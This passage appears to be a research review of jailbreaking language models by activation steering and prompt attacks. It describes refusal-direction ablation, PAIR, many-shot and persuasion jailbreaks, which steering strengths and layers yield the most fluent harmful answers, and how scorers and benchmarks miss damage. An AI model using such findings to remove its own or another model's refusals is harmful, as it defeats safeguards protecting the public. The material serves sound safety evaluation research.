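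The best solution is to report the coherent harmful rate over all requests together with the collapse rate from the same run. Dang and Ngo recommend something close to this. If the coherent harmful rate is 30% and the collapse rate is 50%, readers need both figures to work out that 60% of the coherent answers were harmful and that the remaining 20% of all answers were neither harmful nor degenerate.

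### Why a collapsed model isn't a safe one

Even the best counting method describes a model only at the steering strength researchers tested. A safe model declines harmful requests and answers harmless ones, but a collapsed model can do neither.

To strengthen refusals, Dang and Ngo reversed the sign of ordinary ablation on Gemma-2-9B and used a strength of 1.5. The attack success rate was 0.0% according to both classifiers, but 95% of all answers had collapsed, including every answer to 350 harmless prompts. The model had become useless, and the 0.0% rate is based on at most a few dozen fluent answers.

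Edits that remove refusals may work better when they are weaker, as they did on Qwen3.5-27B. At a strength of 1.25, ordinary ablation made 83% of Gemma-2-9B's answers collapse, and the attack success rate, as scored by the HarmBench classifier, was 6.7%. At a strength of 0.5, only 1% collapsed and the success rate was 20.8%, compared with 2.1% for the unsteered model. Testing only at 1.25 would underestimate the risk by a factor of three.

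Although the rate was lower at 1.25, the figures show no sign that the model had started refusing again. About 41 of its 240 answers were fluent, and the classifier labelled 16 answers harmful. Even if three of those 16 were loops, 13 of the 41 fluent answers, or 32%, were harmful, compared with about 21% at a strength of 0.5. This increase could be misleading, because the fluent answers at 1.25 may come from requests that the model was more willing to answer anyway.

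How much this matters depends on who controls the steering strength. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can reduce the strength until the text is readable again. Users of a hosted model that a company steers at a fixed strength can't do this, and a collapsed model gives them little help, harmful or otherwise. The company would presumably notice that the product had stopped working and reduce the strength, and it would then need to test the model again at the new setting.

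## Whether coherent steered answers contain usable hazardous detail

A coherent answer to a harmful request can still be wrong, and the steering studies described so far mostly rely on keyword checks, classifiers and judge models that can't reliably detect such errors. The best evidence on accuracy comes from studies of prompt-based jailbreaks, which reduce a model's ability by anywhere from almost nothing to nearly all of it, depending on the method.

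### From willingness to practical help

Five properties determine whether an answer would help someone do harm:

- Willingness: the model tries to answer instead of declining.
- Fluency: a person can read and follow the text.
- Specificity: the text contains concrete details, such as quantities.
- Correctness: those details are true.
- Practical help: the answer gets a person further than they would have got without it.

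Even a correct harmful answer may give little practical help to someone who already has the information, or to a beginner who lacks the skill to follow it.

| Measure | Willingness | Fluency | Specificity | Correctness | Practical help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | partly | no | no | no | no |
| Coherence score | no | yes | no | no | no |
| HarmBench classifier | yes | partly | partly | no | no |
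| StrongREJECT rubric | yes | indirectly | yes | only how convincing the text is | no |
| Accuracy on questions with known answers | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| Trial with human participants | indirectly | indirectly | indirectly | indirectly | yes |

The coherent harmful rate doesn't measure correctness or practical help either.

### What removing a refusal can't add

Steering doesn't change the weights, which store what the model has learned. A steering vector has only a few thousand numbers per layer and usually adds the same ones at every token, so it can't supply a procedure the model never learned. Some vectors improve a model's reasoning, but presumably by helping it use abilities it already has. The natural benchmark for a steered model is therefore the same model with its refusals removed.

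In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave Meta's Llama 3.1 models 1,000 multiple-choice questions from WMDP, a dataset that tests biosecurity knowledge. Before any training or instruction to refuse the topic, the 8-billion-parameter model got 69.5% right, the 70-billion model 79.2% and the 405-billion model 82.8%. Each question has four options, so guessing would give 25%. If the smallest model guessed whenever it didn't know the answer, it knew about 59% of the answers.

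Errors matter more in a long procedure. If a model has an independent 70% chance of getting each of ten steps right, it has only about a 3% chance of getting all ten right. Real mistakes aren't independent, and an expert could correct some of them, but the people who most need the model's help are less able to correct them.

### StrongREJECT's two capability experiments

Souly and colleagues suspected that jailbreaks make models less capable as well as more compliant. When a safety-trained model answers a harmful request poorly, the cause could be either its safety training or a lack of ability. They therefore ran two experiments in which the model should have complied even without a jailbreak.

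In one experiment, Dolphin, a model whose safety training had been removed, received all 313 StrongREJECT requests with each of 37 prompt jailbreaks applied. In another, GPT-4o received 171 harmless questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, with the same jailbreaks applied. The jailbreaks that avoided the most refusals from three safety-trained models tended to give the lowest StrongREJECT scores on Dolphin and the lowest exam scores on GPT-4o.

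Part of this relationship may come from measuring willingness by keyword matching. A jailbreak that asks for answers in an unusual encoding could produce nonsense, which would make it look effective on the safety-trained models and also lower the capability scores. The experiments are good evidence that many jailbreaks damage answers, but weaker evidence that a jailbreak must do so to work.

Souly and colleagues found exceptions. They describe two methods as effective: persuasive rewording, and PAIR, in which one model keeps rewriting a request until another gives a useful answer. When they took the best of the 37 jailbreaks for each request, the average StrongREJECT score was at least 0.95 out of 1 on all three safety-trained models. These scores are high partly because each request had many attempts, but they also mean that the judge rated at least one answer to nearly every request as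 specific and convincing.

### The jailbreak tax

Nikolić and colleagues measured correctness directly by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers. They did this in three ways:

- A system prompt told the model not to answer questions on a topic, such as biology or maths.
- Fine-tuning on thousands of examples taught the model to refuse the topic.
- A rewording put school maths problems in a criminal setting, so that a model's existing safety training made it refuse. The researchers called this set EvilMath.

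They then applied eight attacks and checked the answers. The jailbreak tax is the share of the original accuracy that an attack destroys:

tax = (original accuracy - accuracy after the attack) / original accuracy

The accuracy after the attack covers only the questions the model answered, so refusals don't count as mistakes. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model originally solved 93.9% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school maths questions. Under PAIR, it got only about 8% of its answers right, a tax of 91% (the abstract gives the maximum for maths as 92%).

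Other attacks reduced accuracy much less. When the refusals came from a system prompt, adding an instruction to answer anyway had no effect on accuracy. Fine-tuning the refusals away largely preserved accuracy, as did many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with examples of a model answering forbidden questions. But many-shot jailbreaking succeeded on under 20% of the biology questions, so even with no loss of accuracy the model would have answered at most 16% of all the biology questions correctly (20% × 79.2%).

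Nikolić and colleagues found no clear relationship between an attack's success rate and its jailbreak tax, the share of a model's accuracy lost when the attack succeeds. The tax wasn't lower for larger models or higher for harder problems. On the hardest level of a competition maths dataset, the PAIR attack reduced accuracy by more than 80% of its original value, a smaller loss than on school maths.

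PAIR and a similar attack got answers from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku on EvilMath more than 99% of the time, and the jailbreak tax was at most 26%. Because unusual wording might make any problem harder, the researchers compared these answers with answers to a version about unicorns and magic potions. In one example, the correct difference between two workers' pay was 20 kilograms of goods. The model answered the harmless version correctly, but after a jailbreak it explained its reasoning in detail on the criminal version and arrived at 7. A judge who didn't know the correct answer could easily find such an explanation specific and convincing.

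That may be why PAIR did well with the StrongREJECT judge and badly on problems with known answers. But the tasks also differ, because a request for general advice usually keeps its meaning when reworded, while changing one number in a maths problem makes it a different problem. Nikolić and colleagues therefore also tested a version of PAIR instructed not to change the question itself.

None of these results directly measures steering. Souly and colleagues used only prompt jailbreaks, and of the eight attacks Nikolić and colleagues tested, seven work through the prompt and one through fine-tuning. A steered model can lose accuracy because steering disturbs its computation, but not because the question was translated or reworded, since it receives the original question.

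The attacks that barely reduce the model's ability suggest that answering despite a trained refusal needn't reduce it by itself. For steering, the loss would then depend on how much else the edit changes. The fine-tuning result is slightly weaker evidence for this, because the training used correct answers from the same subject, which may have restored or even added some ability.

### Are steered answers more actionable?

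Cao and colleagues make the opposite case. They report that steering produces harmful answers that are more actionable and more coherent than those of models fine-tuned on insecure code. Their evidence includes these results for Qwen3.5-27B:

| Measure | Steered model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent harmful rate, StrongREJECT | 23.32% | 19.81% |
| Coherent harmful rate, HEx-PHI | 35.33% | 28.67% |
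| Unsolicited code content (0–100), StrongREJECT | 11.44 | 40.32 |
| Unsolicited code content (0–100), HEx-PHI | 14.54 | 27.03 |

The 3.5-point gap on StrongREJECT is a difference of 11 answers (73 against 62). If the two models were equally likely to give a coherent harmful answer, chance would produce a gap at least this large in about three out of ten comparisons. It is more convincing that the steered version had the higher rate on both benchmarks for all six models that Cao and colleagues tested.

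Still, the comparison may favour steering. The layers used for Qwen3.5-27B gave the highest rate of the four sets Cao and colleagues compared, while the fine-tuned models may not have had an equivalent search. Fine-tuning also barely worked on Gemma3-12B and Llama3.1-8B, whose fine-tuned versions had lower coherent harmful rates on StrongREJECT than the original models.

The rate measures how often answers pass the harm and coherence tests, not how good those answers are. Any StrongREJECT score above zero passes, so an answer rated 2 out of 5 for specificity and given the lowest rating for convincingness, which scores 0.125, counts as much as a perfect answer.

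The code score doesn't measure correctness either. A bread recipe can give the wrong oven temperature whether it is written in plain prose or printed by an unnecessary computer program. Cao and colleagues state that this score doesn't measure harmfulness, coherence or relevance, and that their coherence score doesn't establish factual correctness. They also average the code score over each model's own coherent harmful answers, so the averages of 11.44 and 40.32 cover different sets of requests.

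Steered answers have less irrelevant material to remove, based on their lower code score, which makes them easier to use if the rest is correct. The size of this advantage depends on the model. For Qwen2.5-32B on StrongREJECT, the code scores were 4.22 with steering and 5.88 with fine-tuning.

The direct evidence that steered answers are more actionable consists of selected examples. In two of the comparisons, Cao and colleagues chose requests that the fine-tuned model refused and the steered model answered, a choice that will always favour the steered model. The reverse must also have happened for some requests, because the fine-tuned model had higher coherent harmful rates in two of StrongREJECT's six categories. The two chosen requests concern ways to damage someone's reputation, so answering them requires a willingness to be malicious but no technical knowledge. One steered answer received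 a perfect score of 1.00 even though it stopped mid-sentence.

Other results do suggest that steered answers contain details. At a strength of 2.5, using the layers from the strength series, the average StrongREJECT score over all 313 requests was 0.41. If at most 81% of the answers received any credit, those answers averaged above 0.5, and a score that high requires more than an empty agreement to help. But the scores reflect a judge's view of how specific and convincing the answers were, and they cover only the steered model.

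To test the claim properly, experts could rate both models' answers to the same requests without knowing which model wrote them. They would need to include requests that only one of the models answered, and rate correctness separately from style.

### Why StrongREJECT can't reveal rare expertise

Souly and colleagues chose requests that someone with internet access could answer well within an hour. This makes the answers easy to check and keeps published answers from becoming a source of dangerous information. They also made sure moderately capable models could answer the requests.

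A high score therefore shows that a model has stopped refusing and can write something a layperson could have put together from public sources. Such answers may still save a malicious user time, especially if they have many requests. But a high score isn't evidence that the model can provide knowledge that only a few specialists have, and a small model could score as well as a much more knowledgeable one.

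The same choice could hide damage from steering. If an edit left common knowledge intact but disrupted long calculations or rarely used facts, StrongREJECT scores might hardly change. Nikolić and colleagues didn't find a higher tax on harder maths problems, which is some evidence against this concern. But their attacks changed the prompt, and editing activations could have a different effect.

### Confident but false answers

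In *"Not Aligned" is Not "Malicious"*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue that many apparent jailbreaks are hallucinations. Some of these answers oppose the harmful request, while others wander off the subject, are incoherent, or give false instructions.

The BabyBLUE benchmark checks answers in three stages. First, the HarmBench classifier and an uncensored language model decide whether the answer is harmful. The second stage tests whether it is coherent and uses the information in the request. The final stage depends on the type of request. If the request is for code, the benchmark runs the code in an isolated environment. For technical questions, an uncensored model compares the answer with reference answers from human experts.

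On the 100 requests added for the BabyBLUE benchmark, seven jailbreaks on Vicuna-7B had success rates of 29% to 65% according to the HarmBench classifier, but only 20% to 30% according to BabyBLUE's stricter checks. Human experts reviewed 200 answers and judged 90 harmful.

| Scorer | Answers flagged | Flagged and harmful | Harmful but missed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword scorer | 95 | 40 | 50 | 47.5% |
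| HarmBench classifier | 110 | 70 | 20 | 55% |
| BabyBLUE | 79 | 68 | 22 | 39.5% |
| Human experts | – | – | – | 45% |

The keyword scorer's overall rate is closest to the experts', but only because its false positives nearly offset the harmful answers it missed. More than half of the answers it flagged were harmless, and it missed more than half of the harmful ones. BabyBLUE was correct on 86% of the answers it flagged, compared with 64% for the HarmBench classifier, and it missed only slightly more harmful answers.

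These figures don't show how many of the classifier's 40 false alarms were factually wrong answers, because they may also include incoherent and irrelevant ones. Half of the sample came from the researchers' own dataset, which they designed to contain cases that are difficult for existing scorers. When BabyBLUE has no expert reference, it relies on a language model's knowledge, so it can't reliably check facts outside that knowledge.

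Mei and colleagues mention that changing a model's hidden states can degrade its answers, as changing the prompt can, but they don't measure how often steering produces false instructions. Later work doesn't measure this either. According to Nguyen and colleagues, Cai and colleagues (2025) also distinguish breaking a safeguard from giving an informative and reliable answer. Nguyen and colleagues add that earlier studies of this kind don't establish that an automated score measures actual harm.

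*Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (2026), a survey, goes further and argues that hallucinated answers haven't truly bypassed a model's safety restrictions. This is right for an answer that opposes the request, but not for false instructions given to fulfill it. In that case the model failed to refuse, and its answer was unhelpful only because it lacked the correct information. A more knowledgeable model with the same weakness could give a correct answer. False instructions can also hurt people, for example by causing an accident when someone follows them.

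### Safer ways to measure correctness

Researchers could adapt the method of Nikolić and colleagues to steering without producing any dangerous text. They would record an open-weight model's accuracy on harmless questions, then train the model to refuse those questions. They could then compute a steering direction from the refusals, steer the model at several strengths, and count the refusals, incoherent answers, wrong answers and correct answers.

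Suppose the original model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. Under moderate steering, the retrained model answers 90 questions and gets 63 right. Its accuracy on answered questions is 70%, so the tax is 12.5%. Under stronger steering, it answers all 100 but gets only 20 right, and the tax is 75%. The stronger setting would score better on a refusal check, although it gives less than a third as many correct answers.

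Retraining could itself damage the model, so the design needs a check on other subjects. Nikolić and colleagues found little sign of such damage. After training to refuse maths, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 84.6% on questions from the social sciences and humanities, compared with 83.6% before. It would also help to steer the original model with the same vector. That model never refused the questions, so any loss of accuracy would come from the steering and not from a remaining tendency to refuse.

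The main uncertainty is whether an artificial refusal behaves like a real one. Training on fewer than 10,000 examples may leave a shallower refusal than a developer's safety training, and a weaker edit may be enough to remove it. EvilMath avoids this problem by relying on the model's existing safety training, but only the story around each math problem is harmful. Multiple-choice questions are also limited because the model needs to produce only one correct letter, so it might pass even if steering would ruin a page of instructions.

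Nikolić and colleagues suggest that developers give researchers access to versions of their models without safety training. Comparing the attacked model with such a version on real harmful requests would show how much ability the attack destroyed. They propose using tasks that researchers can check reliably, for example in cybersecurity.

### How to measure practical help

Even a correct answer may not help someone who lacks the skill to use it. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a laboratory with 153 people who had little or no lab experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without language models, and 77 to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, but the trial didn't test steering.

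Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that model the steps for producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and chose their own materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Assessors judged the results without knowing each participant's group.

The main measure was completion of the three core tasks. Four people in the language-model group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed them. Nine successes are too few to estimate the effect precisely, and the results are compatible with anything from a reduction of about three quarters to a 2.6-fold increase in the completion rate.

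Other measures suggest a modest benefit. In the language-model group, 68.8% completed the cell culture task, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, but the difference just missed statistical significance. The researchers also combined all five tasks in an analysis they planned only after seeing the low completion rates. They estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps they tracked, more people reached the step in the language-model group than in the internet group.

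In the chat records, the models gave participants usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture but often gave incorrect genetic sequences and reagents for another task, which may explain why the benefit was small. The language-model group made its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group but asked for the correct ones about as often. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. A judge reading only the models' answers would have missed most of these findings.

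Hong and colleagues tested models from mid-2025, so the result may not hold for newer ones. It also doesn't show how much help a steered model would give. To measure that, a trial would need three groups, one with internet access alone, one with the original model, and one with the steered model. All three would work on a harmless skill that the original model is willing to teach. The difference in performance between the two model groups would show how much steering reduces the model's practical usefulness.

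If success were as rare as it was here, such a trial would need roughly 300 people per group to reliably detect a doubling from 6.6%, about four times as many as Hong and colleagues had. A trial that used an easier task or counted completed steps would need fewer.

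## What standard capability tests show and miss

As evidence that a model remains capable after it stops refusing, researchers usually cite its scores on harmless material, such as multiple-choice exams, school arithmetic and ordinary text. Ablation usually has little effect on these scores. But the scores can stay the same while most of a model's prose changes, and ablation often affects responses to harmless prompts much less than responses to harmful ones.

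### What each test requires

In MMLU, the model only has to choose one of four letters and never has to write a sentence.

GSM8K, the set of school maths questions, requires the model to write out its reasoning and end with a number, which the scorer compares with the correct one. The model usually gets a question wrong if it falls into a loop or makes a wrong step, so this test is the closest of the three to writing a real answer.

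Prediction loss, or cross-entropy, is measured on existing text, so the model doesn't write anything. A loss of 0.24 means that the model gave the correct next tokens a typical probability of 79% (e^-0.24). The model always sees the correct preceding text, so its own mistakes never enter the context and a loop can't start.

### The 2024 results

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi and colleagues tested 13 chat models before and after a weight edit mathematically equivalent to ablating the refusal direction throughout the model. The first row below gives the average change across all 13 models, and the other rows give scores before and after the edit.

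| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average change | -0.5 | -0.8 | -3.2 |
| Qwen 7B | 56.8 → 54.8 | 48.1 → 41.8 | 51.6 → 47.9 |
| Yi 34B | 74.9 → 73.5 | 65.0 → 65.5 | 55.4 → 51.9 |
| Llama-3 70B | 79.9 → 79.8 | 91.2 → 90.8 | 61.8 → 59.5 |
| Gemma 2B | 36.9 → 36.8 | 11.1 → 10.8 | 45.8 → 40.4 |

Apart from TruthfulQA, most changes were too small to distinguish from noise. The main exceptions were Qwen 7B, which lost 13% of its original arithmetic score, and Yi 34B, which did worse on MMLU and a test of common sense. Qwen 7B's larger loss in arithmetic would make sense if longer answers break more easily, but Yi 34B's arithmetic score rose slightly. Some of the small changes are uninformative. Gemma 2B solved only 11% of the arithmetic problems to begin with, so its score could not fall far.

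Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, fell for all 13 models, by 1.0 to 5.9 points. Arditi and colleagues note that its questions cover conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, topics on which models with and without safety training may understandably answer differently. In their example, when asked why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, the original Llama-3 8B rejects the premise, while the edited model grants that there is no definitive proof and then suggests reasons for a cover-up.

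If this explanation is right, editing leaves the models' knowledge intact but makes them more likely to accept false premises. That could still make their harmful answers less accurate, since a person who asks for help with something they don't understand may well start from a wrong assumption.

The researchers also ran the exams without the chat template, the markers that separate the user's message from the model's answer, to match a public leaderboard. This is reasonable for comparing a model with its edited version. But they had computed the refusal direction from activations at the template tokens after the user's message. Without those tokens, the activations may contain less of that direction to remove, so the edit may have less effect.

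Prediction loss was a more sensitive measure on the model's own text. On web text, ablation raised the loss by about the same amount in Qwen 1.8B (0.017) and Qwen 7B (0.018), although only the larger model had clearly lost exam performance. On answers that each model had written before the edit, the loss rose by 0.009 in Qwen 1.8B and 0.036 in Qwen 7B. Activation addition raised Qwen 7B's loss on its own answers far more, from 0.242 to 0.479. This lowers the typical probability per token from 79% to 62%, compared with 76% under ablation. Arditi and colleagues concluded that ablation is the more surgical edit, but they considered each of their coherence measures flawed in various ways.

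### Level scores, different prose

In *Centered Ablation*, Dang and Ngo compared exam scores with written answers from the same edited models. They used 1,000 MMLU questions and 100 harmless instructions, and counted an answer as rewritten if its string similarity to the unsteered answer was below 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows the results for ordinary ablation at the last layer, with a judge's net preference for the steered answers in the last column.

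| Model | MMLU | Answers rewritten | Net preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 43.5 → 42.8 | 59.2% | +1.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 67.9 → 68.0 | 30.2% | +9.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.5 → 71.4 | 35.2% | +2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 61.1 → 60.9 | 67.5% | -5.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 56.4 → 57.1 | 87.5% | +0.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.0 → 64.0 | 45.8% | -10.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 56.5 → 55.8 | 44.2% | -6.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.8 → 69.4 | 73.2% | +0.5 |

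No model's MMLU score changed by more than 0.7 points. Gemma-2-2B's score rose by 0.7 points, while seven out of eight of its answers changed substantially.

For example, suppose an exam asks which gas makes bread rise, and the model scores A at 3, B (carbon dioxide) at 6, and C and D at 2 each. An edit that moves every score by up to one point can't change the model's answer, because B will still score at least 5 and the other letters at most 4.

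Now suppose the model answers the same question in prose, and the two best opening words are "Carbon" with a score of 6.0 and "Bread" with 5.8. A shift of 0.3 is enough to swap them:

- Before: "Carbon dioxide makes bread rise. Yeast produces it by feeding on sugar."
- After: "Bread rises because yeast feeds on sugar and gives off carbon dioxide."

The second answer counts as rewritten even though it contains the same facts. In prose, the edit can also change a token at up to 256 positions instead of one, and every token after the first change is generated from a different context.

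The exam's scoring also hides damage. Dang and Ngo took the highest-scoring of the four answer letters as the model's answer, without generating any text. If a code fragment scored higher than all four letters, the model would write that fragment, but the top letter would still be recorded as its answer. Gemma-2-9B lost only 0.4 points on MMLU under the same edit that turned half of its answers to harmful requests into loops.

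The model had not necessarily lost the ability to write. On 100 GSM8K problems, which did require it to generate text, Gemma-2-9B scored 84% before the edit and 83% after it. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 82% to between 79% and 81%, depending on the direction, and Qwen2.5-7B stayed at 90%. With so few problems, differences of a few points could be chance, but a model that looped on half of them would have scored far lower.

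### Was the rewriting a loss?

Dang and Ngo had Qwen3-8B compare steered and unsteered answers to test whether the rewritten answers were worse. They presented each pair in both orders and counted a win or loss only if the judge chose the same answer both times. Net preference, the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses, stayed within 10 points of zero in 23 of 24 combinations of model and ablation method, so most of the rewriting did not make the answers measurably worse.

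Gemma-2-2B's steered answers won about as often as they lost, which is good evidence against reading the 87.5% as damage. String similarity measures how much the text changes, and some models change their wording after even a small disturbance.

However, the comparison would miss smaller losses. Between 68% and 88% of the verdicts were ties, and with 80% ties the net preference can't go beyond 20 points in either direction, so a result of -10 is not negligible. For Llama-3.1-8B under ordinary ablation, it means the steered answer lost about 14% of the comparisons and won about 4%. An eight-billion-parameter judge may also miss factual errors, especially when the answers read equally well.

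Gemma-2-9B with an offset was the only combination outside the 10-point range. The offset variant of ablation measures each activation's component from the harmless average instead of from zero. The steered model's answers lost 28% of the comparisons and won 4.5%. It scored 70.0 on MMLU, slightly above the unsteered model's 69.8, so MMLU did not detect the clearest loss of quality in the study.

### Side effects in SteeringSafety

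*SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) is a broader benchmark that combines 18 datasets to measure how steering one behaviour changes others. The researchers applied five steering methods to Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B to remove refusals, reduce hallucinations or reduce bias. Their measure of side effects, called entanglement, is the root mean square of the changes on all datasets outside the target, so gains and losses don't cancel out.

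Reasoning changed by less than 2% on average, whatever the steering target, but scores for social behaviours, which include sycophancy and encouraging users to keep chatting, fell by up to 76%. Removing refusals lowered scores on short moral dilemmas by up to 26%, with severe losses on Llama-3.1-8B and negligible ones on Qwen2.5-7B. It also made models more sycophantic, which could reduce accuracy if sycophantic models are more likely to confirm users' mistakes.

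The reasoning result applies only to fairly gentle edits. Before testing a setting, Siu and colleagues measured how much it changed the model's next-token probabilities on harmless instructions, and discarded the setting if the average Kullback–Leibler divergence was above 0.1. This divergence is zero when the probabilities are unchanged, and shifting two tokens from 50% each to 71% and 29% would bring it close to the limit. The main results therefore exclude the settings most likely to damage harmless answers. Removing this filter made steering more effective against refusals and hallucinations but often more than doubled the side effects.

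No setting for ordinary ablation of refusals on Gemma-2-2B passed the filter, so the main results don't include this combination. Gemma-2-2B's harmless answers changed the most of any model in Dang and Ngo's study, though the two studies edited different layers.

The average also includes methods that barely removed refusals, and edits that change a model's behavior very little tend to have few side effects. The two ablation methods were by far the most effective here, so their side effects are more relevant to jailbreaks than the average over all five methods.

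Finally, the reasoning tests required little writing. Two of them, GPQA (expert-level science questions) and ARC-C (simpler science questions), are multiple-choice exams. The researchers scored them by searching the output for the correct answer, so the model had to produce the answer, which comparing its scores for the four answer letters would not require. A test of long-context reasoning also showed minimal changes, but it uses long inputs, not long answers. Herbster and colleagues point out that the benchmark does not measure whether steered text stays coherent.

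### Edits that do lower the scores

Standard tests can detect damage from stronger or differently designed edits. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* that activation addition strong enough to succeed on 30% to 40% of requests lowered Gemma-2-9B's benchmark performance by 10% to 20%. The losses were largest on tasks that need a lot of reasoning. Last-layer ablation barely lowered the same model's MMLU score. A likely reason is that a last-layer edit comes after the model has worked out its answer, whereas an earlier edit can disrupt that computation.

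The same study proposes a measure of collateral damage that predicts such losses. It squares the unintended change along each direction in activation space and gives more weight to directions that ordinary text uses heavily. On Qwen2.5-14B, the measure's correlation with accuracy was below -0.9 on all six benchmarks. This is weaker evidence for the measure if the comparison mainly covers different steering strengths, because almost any measure of the edit's size would then rise as accuracy fell.

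Herbster and colleagues also found capability losses when they steered Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B toward honesty or compassion. They tested the models on MMLU and on two benchmarks of free-form answers, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval. Adding the same vector to every token caused the largest losses. The researchers had chosen settings that kept the coherence score at 90% or more of the unsteered model's, so text can remain fluent while the model becomes less capable.

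A clear drop in a standard test score is good evidence that steering has damaged the model, but an unchanged score is only weak evidence that it hasn't.

### Why harmless prompts may not be representative

Last-layer ablation usually acts more strongly on harmful requests than on harmless ones. The collapse index, which measures the relative size of the edit, was higher on harmful prompts in all eight models that Dang and Ngo tested. In Qwen2.5-7B, it was 0.47 on harmful prompts and 0.04 on harmless ones. The edit hardly affects this model on harmless prompts, so its MMLU score is almost certain to stay the same.

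The effect on the first token of an answer can differ even more between harmful and harmless prompts. For Qwen3-4B, Dang and Ngo calculated that ablation would change the first token on 96% of harmful prompts but only 4% of harmless ones. Llama-3.2-3B was an exception. Ablation rarely stopped it from refusing, so the first token would change on only 8% of harmful prompts, compared with 25% of harmless ones.

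The difference in edit strength between harmful and harmless prompts may shrink once an answer is under way. In Gemma-2-9B with centered ablation, the cosine between the activation and the direction was 0.27 at the first token of answers to harmful requests and between 0.09 and 0.13 afterwards. On harmless answers it was at most 0.04. The edit was therefore strongest where the model begins to refuse or comply, and weaker in the later text, which would contain any practical details. This is somewhat reassuring about testing capability on harmless prompts, but it comes from one model and one kind of ablation.

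Standard capability tests can miss the effects of conditional steering entirely. This method steers the model only if a prompt's activations resemble those of the target category, so a test with harmless questions may never trigger it. The score would then reflect the unsteered model's capability.

An exam about hazardous subjects doesn't fully solve the problem, because the format matters too. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* uses questions from WMDP, the hazardous-knowledge dataset, to argue that requiring a lettered answer itself weakens refusal. It compares how closely activations align with the refusal direction in multiple-choice and open-ended questions. If the format changes that alignment, ablating the direction will remove a different amount from the activations for a lettered question than for a request for written instructions on the same subject.

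### What a matched test would need

A steering version of the experiments by Nikolić and colleagues would use questions that the model refuses but that have known answers. To match an attack, it would also need the same edit, strength and chat template as the attack, and answers as long as those to real harmful requests. Before generating any text, researchers could measure the cosine similarity between the model's activations on the test questions and the refusal direction. If it were much lower than for harmful requests, the questions would be a poor substitute for them.

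Testing how much steering degrades answers to questions the original model would refuse would require at least three scores. Suppose the original model answers 80% of a set of harmless questions correctly, and the steered model answers 78% of them correctly but only 60% of reworded versions that the original would refuse. A standard evaluation would report only the first two scores, a loss of 2 points. The other 18 points could come from a stronger effect of steering on refused questions or from the rewording. To separate these causes, a fourth score could be taken from an unsteered copy of the model without refusal training, answering the reworded questions. If that copy scored 79%, the rewording would explain almost none of the loss.

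## How the place and form of the edit change the trade-off

Two edits of the same size can do very different amounts of damage to the text, depending on which layers and tokens they affect and whether they change an activation's length or only its direction. The best-supported result is that edits that leave some activations unchanged do less damage to the text. The evidence on the choice of layers is weaker.

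### Early, middle and late layers

Korznikov and colleagues compared depths by adding 1,000 random directions to Llama3-8B, one layer at a time. Compliance with a single harmful request was highest when they edited the middle layers. Editing early layers also worked, but compliance dropped sharply in late ones.

They scaled each push to the average length of the activations at the edited layer. Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, found that activations grow roughly exponentially with depth in all six models they measured, so a push of fixed length would have been strong in early layers and weak in late ones. That difference alone could have produced much the same pattern.

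Korznikov and colleagues suggest that refusal is easiest to disturb in the middle layers because the decision to refuse forms there. Late edits may also be less effective because they have few layers left to disrupt. They have to change the token scores almost directly, and few random directions would lower the score of an apology. The judge also counted incoherent text as safe, so low compliance after late edits could mean that the model kept refusing or that its text broke down. The share of incoherent answers at each layer would show which happened.

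Edits at late layers can evidently work too, if their direction is related to refusal. In the first version of the same study, adding features from a sparse autoencoder about two thirds of the way up Llama3.1-8B produced 11% compliance over 100 requests. Dang and Ngo's edits after the last layer also greatly increased Gemma-2-9B's compliance.

Other studies found the strongest effects at other depths. Cao and colleagues report that steering middle-to-late layers generally gave the strongest and most stable effect. Herbster and colleagues tried every layer of Llama-3.3-70B and found that steering toward honesty or compassion worked best about a third of the way up. Just above that point, large uniform pushes toward compassion severely damaged coherence. Izawa and colleagues found that the direction for a persona changed abruptly at one attention layer and then stayed stable. This layer was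 near the middle of Llama-3.1-8B but in the later part of Qwen2.5-7B. These studies steered different behaviours in different models, so their results don't contradict each other, but they give little reason to expect one best depth for all models.

### Why groups of layers are hard to compare

Cao and colleagues steered groups of consecutive layers and found large differences even between neighbouring groups. But the groups don't all contain the same number of layers, so the comparison mixes depth with strength.

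If every edited layer adds a push of length 1 in the same direction, a group of ten layers shifts the residual stream by 10 in total, and a group of fifteen shifts it by 15. That 50% difference could matter a lot, because in the strength series on Qwen3.5-27B, raising the strength by 25%, from 2 to 2.5, more than quadrupled the number of coherent harmful answers. Even if depth has no effect, a larger group might therefore do better because its total shift is closer to the one that produces the most coherent harmful answers, or worse because it goes past that point.

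The way Cao and colleagues build their vectors adds to the problem. Each layer's vector is a difference between two residual streams. Because residual streams carry forward what earlier layers added, each vector probably contains much of the previous layer's vector. Adding both vectors applies the shared part twice, and steering a longer run of layers applies it many times.

Differences between runs are also large. Two results for the same layers at strength 3 differ by ten points, and the gap is unexplained. It is about as large as the gap between those layers and the layers used in the strength series.

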